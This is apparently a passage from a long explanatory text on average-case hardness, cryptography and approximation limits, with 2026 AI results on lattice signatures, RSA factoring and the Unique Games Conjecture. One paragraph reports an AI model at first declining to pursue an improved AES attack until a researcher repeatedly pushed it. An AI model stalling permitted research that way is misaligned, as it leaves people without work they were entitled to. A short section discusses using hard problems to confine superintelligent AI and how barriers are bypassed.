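O(σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4))

moves. Making the noise a hundred times smaller now multiplies the bound by 10, whereas it multiplied the original by 10^60. They also proved that the dependence on σ is the best possible for any simplex method, up to logarithmic factors, because some of the perturbed shapes have corners that are that many moves apart.

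The noise is still not very realistic. Most constraints in a practical linear program involve only a few variables, so most of the data are exact zeros, and random noise would make all of them nonzero. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) instead models the software along with its input, and proves polynomial running time under assumptions about how real simplex programs scale their data and tolerate small errors.

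Extending smoothed analysis to SAT is difficult. Williams and colleagues noted that it works well for problems with continuous numbers but that its use for discrete ones is unclear. A clause can't change by a tiny amount, and replacing a single "x" with "not x" can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

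## Problems that stay hard on typical instances

The inputs that slow the simplex method down are so isolated that adding a little random noise to one produces an input the method solves quickly. For some other problems, all known fast methods fail on nearly every instance drawn from a simple random source. Typical instances can therefore be hard, and "typical" has a clear meaning only when the source of the instances is specified.

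### What it means to be hard on average

Leonid Levin, the co-discoverer of NP-completeness, gave the standard definition of what it means for a problem to be easy on average in 1986. It applies to a problem together with a probability distribution over its instances. An algorithm can meet the obvious requirement, a polynomial average running time, on one type of computer and fail it on another. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every n-bit instance except one, which takes 2^n. If all 2^n instances are equally likely, the average is about n + 1. On a computer that needs the square of the original number of steps, the slow instance takes 2^(2n) steps and adds 2^n to the average by itself.

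Levin's solution was to take a small power of the running time before averaging. An algorithm with running time T is polynomial on average if there are constants C and ε above 0 such that

the average of T^ε over instances of size n is at most C × n.

With ε = 1/2, the slow instance adds only 1 to the average on the second computer. Under the definition, at most a fraction δ of instances take more than (Cn/δ)^(1/ε) steps, so very slow instances may exist but must be rare. A problem is hard on average for a given distribution if no algorithm meets this standard.

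An NP-hardness proof doesn't show that typical instances are hard, because reductions tend to produce peculiar instances. The reduction from Hamilton cycle to the travelling salesman problem, for example, produces only maps where every distance is 1 or 2. In 2003 Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed that a broad class of reductions can't derive average-case hardness in NP from NP-hardness, unless a widely held conjecture related to P ≠ NP is false.

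For the permanent, the quantity in the VP ≠ VNP theorem, typical tables are provably about as hard as the worst ones. If a program computes permanents modulo a large prime and is right on nearly all random n × n tables, we can use it to find the permanent of any particular table M. We pick a random table R and run the program on M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + (n+1)R. Each of these tables is uniformly random on its own, so the program is probably right on all of them. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial of degree n in t, so the n + 1 answers determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of M. Nobody knows a similar method for SAT.

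### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that are compatible with what theorists can prove. Fortnow summarises them in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*. The last column below adds what an AI system could do in each world, assuming that the algorithms are also fast in practice.

| World | What is true there | What an AI system could do |
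|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equivalent for practical purposes | Find optimal schedules and any reasonably short proof, and break nearly all encryption |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solve nearly every instance it meets, and still break nearly all encryption |
| Pessiland | People can generate hard instances, but not hard instances with known solutions | Fail on some typical instances, although people could not use this hardness to keep secrets from it |
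| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Read messages between strangers who have only an open channel, but not between people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Read neither kind of message unless it steals a key or finds a mistake in the software |

According to Fortnow, most theorists believe we live in Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible, but nobody has proved it. A proof of P ≠ NP would exclude only Algorithmica, where P = NP. Anyone who infers from P ≠ NP that AI must struggle with everyday planning also has to exclude Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Even in Cryptomania, the hard instances may come from cryptographers rather than from airlines or factories.

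### Random 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT is the best-studied source of hard typical instances. For each clause, a program picks three variables at random and negates each with probability one half. The difficulty of the resulting formula depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables.

A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and r clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^(rn). When r exceeds 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas comes earlier, near 4.27 clauses per variable, and becomes more abrupt as n grows. Above 4.27, a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high until r reaches 5.19. The value 4.27 comes from experiments and from calculations by the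 physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina. By 2025, mathematicians had proved only that the change lies between 3.52 and 4.49.

In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque ran the DPLL search on random 3-SAT formulas and found that it took the most steps near the ratio of clauses to variables at which half of the formulas were satisfiable. Most guesses work out when there are few clauses, and a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction when there are many. Near 4.27 clauses per variable, the search gets deep into the formula before a wrong guess leads to a contradiction.

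In 2015, Zongxu Mu and Holger Hoos measured how solving time at this peak grows with the number of variables, n. For complete solvers, which can also prove that no solution exists, the median time grew at roughly 1.03^n, doubling about every 23 variables. At that rate, a formula with 600 variables would take about 7,000 times as long as one with 300, and a formula with 10,000 would take about 10^120 times as long as one with 600. Industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables are sometimes easier to solve than random ones with a thousand.

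Satisfiable formulas are much easier to solve. Mu and Hoos also tested local search programs, which start from a random assignment and change one variable at a time. On satisfiable formulas at the same ratio, the programs' median running times grew only polynomially over the sizes tested. Survey propagation, a method that Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina derived from physics, solved formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2. Neither approach can prove that a formula has no solution, so the difficulty of random 3-SAT lies mostly in finding such proofs.

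Part of this hardness has been proved for clause learning (CDCL). In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at any fixed ratio above the change, almost all random formulas need exponentially long resolution refutations. Other methods can refute most random formulas in polynomial time, but only when the formulas have on the order of n^1.5 clauses, where n is the number of variables. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no polynomial-time method works at every fixed ratio.

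The refutation of ETH in October 2026 changed the theory of random 3-SAT but not its practice. The new algorithms work on every 3-SAT formula, including random ones, so exponential growth such as 1.03^n cannot be the best possible. At a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, they take 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps. Even if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, this is fewer than 1.03^n steps only for formulas with more than about 10^238 variables. Feige's conjecture is not refuted, because the new running time is still far from polynomial. The lower bound for resolution is a proved theorem, so no new algorithm can overturn it.

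### A clique hidden in a random network

The planted clique problem is a random version of Fortnow's search for 300 mutual friends on Facebook. It starts with n points, and a coin flip for each pair decides whether the two are linked. The largest clique, a group in which every two points are linked, then has at most about 2 log₂ n points. Next, k points are chosen at random and every pair of them is linked. The task is to find these k points.

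With a million points, cliques that arise by chance have at most about 40 members, so an exhaustive search can find a planted clique of 200. A program can check groups of about 40 points, of which there are about 10^192, until it finds a clique larger than chance would produce, and then add all the points linked to every member. The search takes n^(O(log n)) steps, or quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

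Fast methods depend on statistical traces of the clique. Each point in the example has 500,000 links, give or take about 500. Belonging to a planted clique of k points adds about k/2 links, or 100 when k is 200, which is too few to stand out from the random variation. A better method builds a table with +1 for each linked pair and −1 for each unlinked pair, then computes the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures its strongest overall pattern. Random noise produces an eigenvalue of about 2√n, while the clique contributes about k. The clique becomes detectable when k exceeds roughly √n, or 1,000 here. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov proved in 1998 that such a method finds cliques of this order.

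A program can find somewhat smaller cliques by guessing some of their members. If it guesses two members correctly and keeps only the points linked to both, about a quarter of the network remains, so the limit falls from 1,000 to 500. Finding a correct pair takes about four million random attempts. To find a clique of 125, the program must guess six members correctly, which takes about 10^23 attempts. This method can find cliques whose size is any constant fraction of √n in polynomial time, but the exponent of the running time rises as the fraction shrinks, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for cliques of size n^0.49.

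Several broad families of methods provably fail below √n. Mark Jerrum proved this in 1992 for a standard random search that moves from clique to clique, and Boaz Barak and colleagues proved it in 2016 for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family based on convex optimisation. Hardness for all algorithms remains a conjecture. Such hardness probably can't follow from NP-hardness, because then every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which contradicts the Satisfiability Hypothesis that replaced ETH. The October algorithms don't help here, since the known search for planted cliques is already much faster than subexponential.

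### The overlap gap property

Fast methods can also fall short when nobody has hidden anything in the network. In the coin-flip network with a million points, cliques of well over 20 members exist, but a program that keeps adding any point linked to every point already chosen usually stops at about 20. Karp asked in 1976 whether a fast method can beat this by any fixed percentage as the number of points grows, and decades of attempts did not produce one.

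David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a partial explanation in 2014, for the related problem of choosing as many points as possible with no two linked. On many random instances, any two near-best solutions are either very similar or very different, and none are in between. This is the overlap gap property. It defeats any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly:

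1. Take two unrelated random networks, A and B, and turn A into B by redrawing one link at a time.
2. Run the algorithm at every stage. Because it is stable, its output changes only a little from one stage to the next.
3. The output for B has little in common with the output for A, because the networks are unrelated.
4. At some stage, the output must therefore overlap with the output for A by an amount inside the gap.
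5. Near-best solutions never overlap by that amount, even when they belong to different stages, so at least one output was not near-best.

Every stage is itself a typical random network, so a stable algorithm can't find near-best solutions reliably. The argument needs no unproved assumption. Researchers have applied versions of it to these classes of algorithm:

- Local algorithms, in which the decision about each point depends only on its surroundings up to a fixed distance.
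- Low-degree polynomials of the input, which can imitate many statistical methods.
- Boolean circuits of sufficiently low depth.
- Random searches that improve a solution in small steps.

One such problem is finding a large set of points in a graph with no links between them. On sparse random graphs with many links per point, a simple greedy algorithm finds sets half the maximum size, and local algorithms and low-degree polynomials can't reliably find much larger ones. In 2023, Gamarnik applied the argument behind this limit to graph neural networks, a common design for learned solvers. A graph neural network with a fixed number of rounds is a local algorithm, so the limit holds however well it is trained.

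The argument does not rule out unstable algorithms. Random systems of linear equations modulo 2 can have the overlap gap property, but Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. It is unstable because changing one equation can alter the entire solution. Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm showed in 2024 that finding shortest paths in certain random networks is another easy problem with the property. The 2026 results could not overturn these theorems, but an AI system could still find an algorithm outside the classes the theorems cover.

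### What cryptography needs

In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, the mathematician John Nash conjectured that for most sufficiently complex ciphers, the work needed to find the key grows exponentially with its length. He did not expect anyone to prove this. Cryptographers still rely on assumptions of this sort. These are stronger than P ≠ NP because the user must be able to quickly generate a problem instance together with its solution, which serves as the key, and an attacker must fail on almost every such instance.

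An NP-hard problem can still be easy on typical instances, as an early encryption system showed. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based the system on Subset Sum, which is NP-complete. The receiver starts with a list in which each number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones. Subset Sum is easy on such a list, because one can repeatedly take the largest number that still fits within the remaining total. The receiver then disguises the list with a secret multiplication and publishes the result. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time way to undo the disguise. Subset Sum remained NP-complete, but the system used only a narrow family of instances, which turned out to be easy.

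RSA, the public-key system from 1977, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large random primes takes a fraction of a second, and anyone who can recover them from the product can compute the private key. Fortnow notes that nobody has shown factoring to be NP-complete, and there is good reason to think it isn't. The yes-or-no version of the problem asks whether a number N has a prime factor below some limit, and both answers have short evidence. Such a factor proves a "yes", and the complete list of prime factors, which a program can multiply together and test for primality, proves a "no". *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) places both factoring and the discrete logarithm, the basis of elliptic-curve cryptography, among the problems with short evidence for both answers. If either were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that it has no solution,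 which most theorists doubt.

RSA could fail even if P ≠ NP. Recht writes in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (30 November 2026) that public-key security rests on "a much simpler complexity question" than P versus NP.

Lattice cryptography has better theoretical support. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that certain random lattice problems are at least as hard as the worst cases of related ones. One problem of this type, learning with errors, is to recover secret numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The worst-case problems in these proofs ask only for approximate answers and are probably not NP-hard, so their hardness is an assumption too. To keep keys short, practical systems use equations with extra algebraic structure, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

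### HAWK and the factoring records

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a weakness in HAWK, a lattice-based method for signing messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model, working with one researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently. One AI agent rejected this approach as infeasible, but another found a way to use it.

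The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to recover because the attack takes exponential time. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but it would also have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The design team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

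Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Mythos made the best attacks on a version with seven of the ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, which doesn't threaten the full cipher. At first the model would not pursue the problem, and in one message it called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It found the improvement after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Taking other people's failed attempts as evidence that the attacks couldn't be improved would have prevented the discovery.

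The RSA records of 2026 owe less to new mathematics. They concern numbers that the company RSA Security published as factoring challenges:

- Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number of 260 digits, on 3 September. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, notes that the previous record, RSA-250, dated from February 2020. AI agents and graphics processors helped, according to kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz.
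- Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude on 19 September, as Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, records. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. The computation took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

The best published method for such numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

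exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor N. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, and the 2,048-bit numbers in common use are about 35 billion times as hard. At the speed of Weis's computation, one of those would take about a trillion processor-years. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1,024-bit keys cheaper, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits remained out of reach.

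### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The estimate for 2,048-bit keys assumes that nobody has a much better method than the sieve. That assumption became doubtful on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and did not name the affected systems. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

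The NSA had urged operators of national security systems on 2 December to speed up the same change. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Waiting is risky even if no attack is practical yet, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

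The replacement standards are based mostly on structured lattices, which AI has also weakened in theory. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, describes a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some of these lattice problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two standard problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The algorithm is useless in practice so far, because breaking even the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Its advantage also grows with the size of each structured block, but the standards fix that size at 256 and add more blocks when they need more security. CIRG also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's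 refutation of ETH.

These cases show how much the reliability of an assumption based on failed attempts depends on who has tried and how hard. HAWK had two years of review, whereas ETH had stood for 27 years and RSA dates from 1977, so age alone was a poor guide. Each result affects only particular problems, so none shows that average-case hardness doesn't exist. Failed attacks by AI also count as evidence. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that lack the extra structure, and CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" of their security. The group asks AI companies to publish which systems withstood their models' attacks and how much effort the companies spent on each.

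### Optiland and the hope of confining AI

In Impagliazzo's scheme, easy NP problems and secure cryptography can't coexist. Fortnow argued in 2022 that the world was nevertheless heading towards "Optiland", where AI and better solvers provide most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptography stays secure. If P equalled NP through a practical algorithm, a program could learn by finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. Training a neural network only approximates this, but it has been enough for translation and face recognition. Machine learning programs also play chess and Go better than any human, although even P = NP might not be enough for perfect play.

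Fortnow attributes cryptography's survival to the source of its problem instances. Cryptographers choose problems to be hard and test them for years, while most other NP problems come from applications or nature and "tend to not be the hardest cases". Both kinds of instance can therefore exist in the same world, which resolves the apparent conflict with Impagliazzo.

In a 2022 article, Fortnow wrote that nobody expected machine learning to break cryptographic protocols, and in a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity he still described the codes as unbreakable. When he wrote about Optiland again in November, AI's success at finding proofs had strengthened the first half of his thesis. The December announcement weakened the second half, at least for some systems now in use. Optiland remains possible if the replacements for those systems stay secure, but its cryptography may need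 regular replacement as AI improves.

Adams relies more heavily on this hardness, hoping that people can use hard problems to confine a superintelligent machine. Adams writes that serious people are mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete, "because computational complexity theory is an incredibly strong mathematical edifice". But complexity theory has not proved that any public-key system is secure. Adams also expects hard problems to confine AI in ordinary settings, where instances are often much easier than those cryptographers choose.

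Attackers can also get past a cryptographic barrier without solving the hard problem behind it. Gwern gives the example of the NSA's use of stolen keys and tapped cables, and Fortnow likewise attributes most successful attacks to faulty software, weak random numbers or human error. AI systems are already good at finding such faults. Before the HAWK result, Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. Cryptography can still keep an AI system from reading a file or forging a signature if the underlying problem is hard, the software is correct and the system doesn't have the key.

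## Near-optimal answers and the limits of approximation

A decryption key that is 99% correct does not work, but a delivery route 1% longer than the shortest is almost as good. For routes, schedules and many other planning tasks, it therefore matters how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer. NP-hard problems are all hard to solve exactly, but some are far easier to approximate than others.

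### Guarantees for different problems

An approximation ratio is the guaranteed quality of an algorithm's answer on every instance, relative to the best possible answer. In a minimisation problem, an algorithm with ratio 1.5 never returns an answer whose value is more than 1.5 times the minimum. In a maximisation problem, an algorithm with ratio 0.9 always achieves at least 90% of the maximum. The ratios below are for polynomial-time algorithms.

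For the knapsack problem, an approximation algorithm can achieve a ratio as close to 1 as anyone wants. A hiker has items with different weights and values, and wants to carry the greatest total value within a weight limit. If the values are small whole numbers, a program can go through the items and record in a table the lightest selection that reaches each total value. Large values would make this table enormous, so the approximation algorithm rounds them down to multiples of a larger unit.

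Suppose there are 100 items and the hiker accepts an error of 1%. The program discards any item that exceeds the limit on its own and sets the unit to 1/10,000 of the highest remaining value. Rounding lowers each item's value by less than one unit, so it lowers the total for any selection by less than 100 units, or 1% of the most valuable item's value. The best selection is worth at least as much as that item, so the error is below 1%. The table covers at most a million totals, and filling it takes about 100 million steps. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes ten times as many steps.

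The travelling salesman problem is harder to approximate. In its metric version, going directly from one city to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Nicos Christofides found an algorithm with ratio 1.5 in 1976:

1. Find the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. It is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour also leaves every city connected.
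2. Find the cities where an odd number of these links meet, and join them in pairs using the smallest possible total length. The best tour, shortened to visit only these cities, consists of two such pairings that alternate along the route. The shorter pairing is therefore at most half as long as the best tour.
3. An even number of links now meets at every city, so a round trip can use each link exactly once. Skip any city that the trip has already visited, which never makes it longer.

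In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the ratio, but their proof guarantees a gain of only about 10^−36.

If the distances can be arbitrary, no constant ratio is possible unless P = NP. Suppose the reduction from the Hamilton cycle problem has 1,000 towns, and towns that no road joins are at distance 10,001 instead of 2. The best tour then has length 1,000 if the roads allow a round trip through every town, and at least 11,000 if they don't. An algorithm with ratio 10 would return a tour of at most 10,000 in the first case, so it would solve the Hamilton cycle problem. Larger distances rule out larger constants in the same way.

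### Random guessing and the 7/8 limit

Max-3-SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible when each clause contains three different variables. A clause such as "x or not y or z" fails for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Averages add up even when clauses share variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7m/8 of m clauses on average, and at least one assignment satisfies at least that many.

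A program can find such an assignment without luck. Suppose the five clauses are "x or y or z", "x or y or not z", "x or not y or z", "x or not y or not z" and "not x or y or not z". A random assignment satisfies 4.375 of them on average. If x is true, the first four hold and the fifth holds with probability 3/4, so the average rises to 4.75. If x is false, the average is 4. The program therefore sets x to true. Setting y to true then satisfies all five clauses. If the program chooses the value with the higher average for each variable in turn, the average never falls, so this method always satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses.

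In some formulas, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. For example, the eight possible clauses on x, y and z each exclude a different assignment, so every assignment satisfies exactly seven of them. An algorithm might still do better on formulas where better assignments exist, but Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed ratio above 7/8 is NP-hard. This holds even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely, as Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues note in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP* (2026). If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program, including an AI system, can guarantee satisfying 88% of the clauses in every such formula.

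### The PCP theorem

An ordinary NP-hardness proof does not rule out excellent approximations. Cook's reduction turns a "no" instance into an unsatisfiable formula, but some assignment may still satisfy every clause except one. To show that approximation is hard, theorists need a reduction that turns "no" instances into formulas where every assignment leaves many clauses unsatisfied.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 concerns the evidence for "yes" answers to NP problems, such as a satisfying assignment or a short tour. It shows that this evidence can be rewritten, with only a polynomial increase in length, so that a checker needs to read just a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however large the instance is. Correct evidence always passes. If the answer is "no", anything presented as evidence fails with probability at least one half.

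The reduction to Max-3-SAT turns each bit of the rewritten evidence into a variable. The checker has polynomially many spot checks, and each depends on a fixed number of bits, so K clauses can express it for some constant K. If the answer is "yes", some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If it is "no", every assignment fails at least half of the checks and breaks at least one clause in each failed check, which is at least 1/(2K) of all clauses. An algorithm that always came closer to the maximum than this could distinguish the two cases, and so solve every problem in NP.

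Håstad obtained the exact limit with a checker that reads three bits and tests whether their sum is odd, or even, as that test requires. If the answer is "yes", some evidence passes nearly all these tests, and if it is "no", no evidence passes more than slightly over half. Each test can be written as four clauses. For example, "x + y + z is odd" becomes four clauses that each exclude one of the four settings with an even sum. When a test fails, exactly one of its clauses fails. In the "no" case, the best evidence therefore satisfies all four clauses in about half the tests and three in the rest, so it satisfies about (1 + 3/4)/2 = 7/8 of all the clauses. Håstad needed a different checker for fully satisfiable formulas.

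### Better gadgets from AlphaEvolve

Theorists call a small replacement such as these four clauses a gadget. Different gadgets translate Håstad's equations into other problems, and a more efficient gadget gives a stronger hardness result. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) searched for gadgets with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs that construct candidates.

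For the metric travelling salesman problem, researchers using AlphaEvolve proved that guaranteeing a ratio of 111/110 is NP-hard. One of AlphaEvolve's gadgets has 12 points and 20 links, and checking it meant testing about 11!, or 40 million, conditions. Earlier work had raised the limit from 5381/5380 to 117/116 in five steps since 1999. Unless P = NP, the new limit means that no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.9% of the shortest. Christofides's algorithm guarantees one within 50%, so the true threshold could still be almost anywhere between the two.

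AlphaEvolve also slightly improved the limit for Max-4-Cut, where the aim is to divide a network's points into four groups so that as many links as possible join different groups. Guaranteeing 0.987 of the maximum is now known to be NP-hard, down from 0.9883. Checking these gadgets takes exponential time, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checking program, which made it about 10,000 times faster. They confirmed the final gadgets with the original, slower program. For three groups, AlphaEvolve's limit of 0.9649 was weaker than the existing record of 16/17, or about 0.941.

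### Cutting a network in two

With two groups, the problem is called maximum cut, or Max-Cut. Assigning each point to a group by coin flip cuts half of the links on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that raises the guaranteed ratio to 0.878:

1. Give each point i a number x_i, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. A link between i and j contributes (1 − x_i x_j)/2 to the total, which is 1 if the cut separates them and 0 otherwise.
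2. Replace each number with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and each product with cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. A method called semidefinite programming finds the arrows with the highest total in polynomial time, up to a tiny error. This total is at least the size of the best cut, because arrows that all lie along one line correspond to ordinary cuts.
3. Slice the space in half through the origin in a random direction, and group the points by the side on which their arrows lie. The slice separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/180°.

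In a triangle, the three arrows spread out at 120° to one another, and each link contributes 3/4, for a total of 2.25. Any slice separates one arrow from the other two, so it cuts two links, the most possible.

The guarantee comes from comparing, for each link, the probability that the slice cuts it, θ/180°, with its contribution to the total, (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio of the first to the second is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the contribution is 0.845, which gives 0.878. The average cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total, and the total is at least as large as the best cut.

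### The Unique Games Conjecture

The constant 0.878 comes from the geometry of one algorithm, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to limit all algorithms. Theorists had proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the maximum cut is NP-hard, but until 2026 they could rule out ratios between 0.878 and 0.941 only by assuming a conjecture that Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002.

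Suppose each point in a network needs a label from 0 to 9, and each link has a rule such as "the label at B is the label at A plus 3", where counting past 9 starts again at 0. This problem is called a "unique game" because the label at one end of a link determines the label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, a program can easily find it by trying each of the ten labels at one point and following the links to fill in the rest. If even the best labelling breaks 1% of the rules, this method can fail, because following a broken rule can give the next point a wrong label, which then affects the points after it. The Unique Games Conjecture is that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99% of the rules can hold together from those in which at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers every more extreme pair of this kind, such as 99.9% and 0.1%.

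In 2004 Khot and others showed that the conjecture would make 0.878 optimal if a certain geometric statement were true, and mathematicians proved that statement soon afterwards. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended the result to all problems where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a fixed type as possible. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, the same kind of semidefinite program gives the best ratio for each of these problems. Brakensiek and colleagues write that the theorem doesn't give the value of that ratio and that its general algorithm is far from practical.

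OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes it as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT and reports that the Lean version fills 475 files, which also contain proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's result about equations. The proof centres on a new code that represents each label as a longer string of bits. Random noise of a special kind rarely changes the decoded label but often disturbs other patterns in the string. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the construction "alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*. She had always believed the conjecture, but many of her colleagues had doubted it.

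OpenAI also proved two of the main consequences without using the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists proofs that it is NP-hard to beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut, or to achieve any ratio below 2 for vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link. The earlier limit for vertex cover was about 1.41.

In this case AI strengthened a limit. Gasarch noted on the Computational Complexity blog that, of his four favourite hardness assumptions (this one, ETH and the two about problems in P), only this one had turned out to be true.

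Human researchers proved a weaker result just before OpenAI released its proof. Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper on a related conjecture, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Their result implies that colouring a network is NP-hard even when three colours are enough and the program may use any larger fixed number, such as 100.

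The table shows these limits as of early December 2026. The row for clauses of any length includes the main result of Brakensiek and colleagues, obtained using the model GPT-6 Astra. Short clauses make that problem harder to approximate, because a random assignment satisfies a one-literal clause only half the time.

| Problem | Ratio that a fast algorithm guarantees | Ratios that are NP-hard to guarantee |
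|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | anything below 1 | 1 |
| Travelling salesman, cities on a flat map | anything above 1 | 1 |
| Travelling salesman, metric | just under 1.5 | 111/110 or lower |
| Travelling salesman, arbitrary distances | no constant | every constant |
| Vertex cover | 2 | anything below 2 |
| Max-3-SAT, three variables per clause | 7/8 | anything above 7/8 |
| Max-SAT, clauses of any length | 0.797 | 0.8734 or higher |
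| Max-Cut | 0.878 | anything above 0.878 |

NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and for unique games this may matter little at ordinary input sizes. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for the problem. Xie explains that OpenAI's reduction is compatible with this algorithm because the exponent in the reduction's size grows extremely fast as the permitted error shrinks. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of length L into a network of size L^1000. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, solving the problem on a network of size N would then take at least about 2^(N^0.001) steps, which is only about two steps when N is a million.

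### How close heuristics get in practice

Like NP-hardness, these limits concern the worst case, and they change with the class of instances. If every point has at most three links, for example, a fast algorithm guarantees about 0.93 of the maximum cut. Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed independently in 1996 that the travelling salesman problem on a flat map can be approximated as closely as desired. The 111/110 limit therefore applies to artificial metrics built from gadgets, not to ordinary maps.

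The World Tour is a travelling salesman instance with 1,904,711 cities, towns and Antarctic research bases. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour, which is 7,515,755,912 metres long, in October 2025. A 2007 computation with the solver Concorde proved that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218,268 metres, so Nagata's tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour. No AI system could shorten it by more than 3,538 kilometres.

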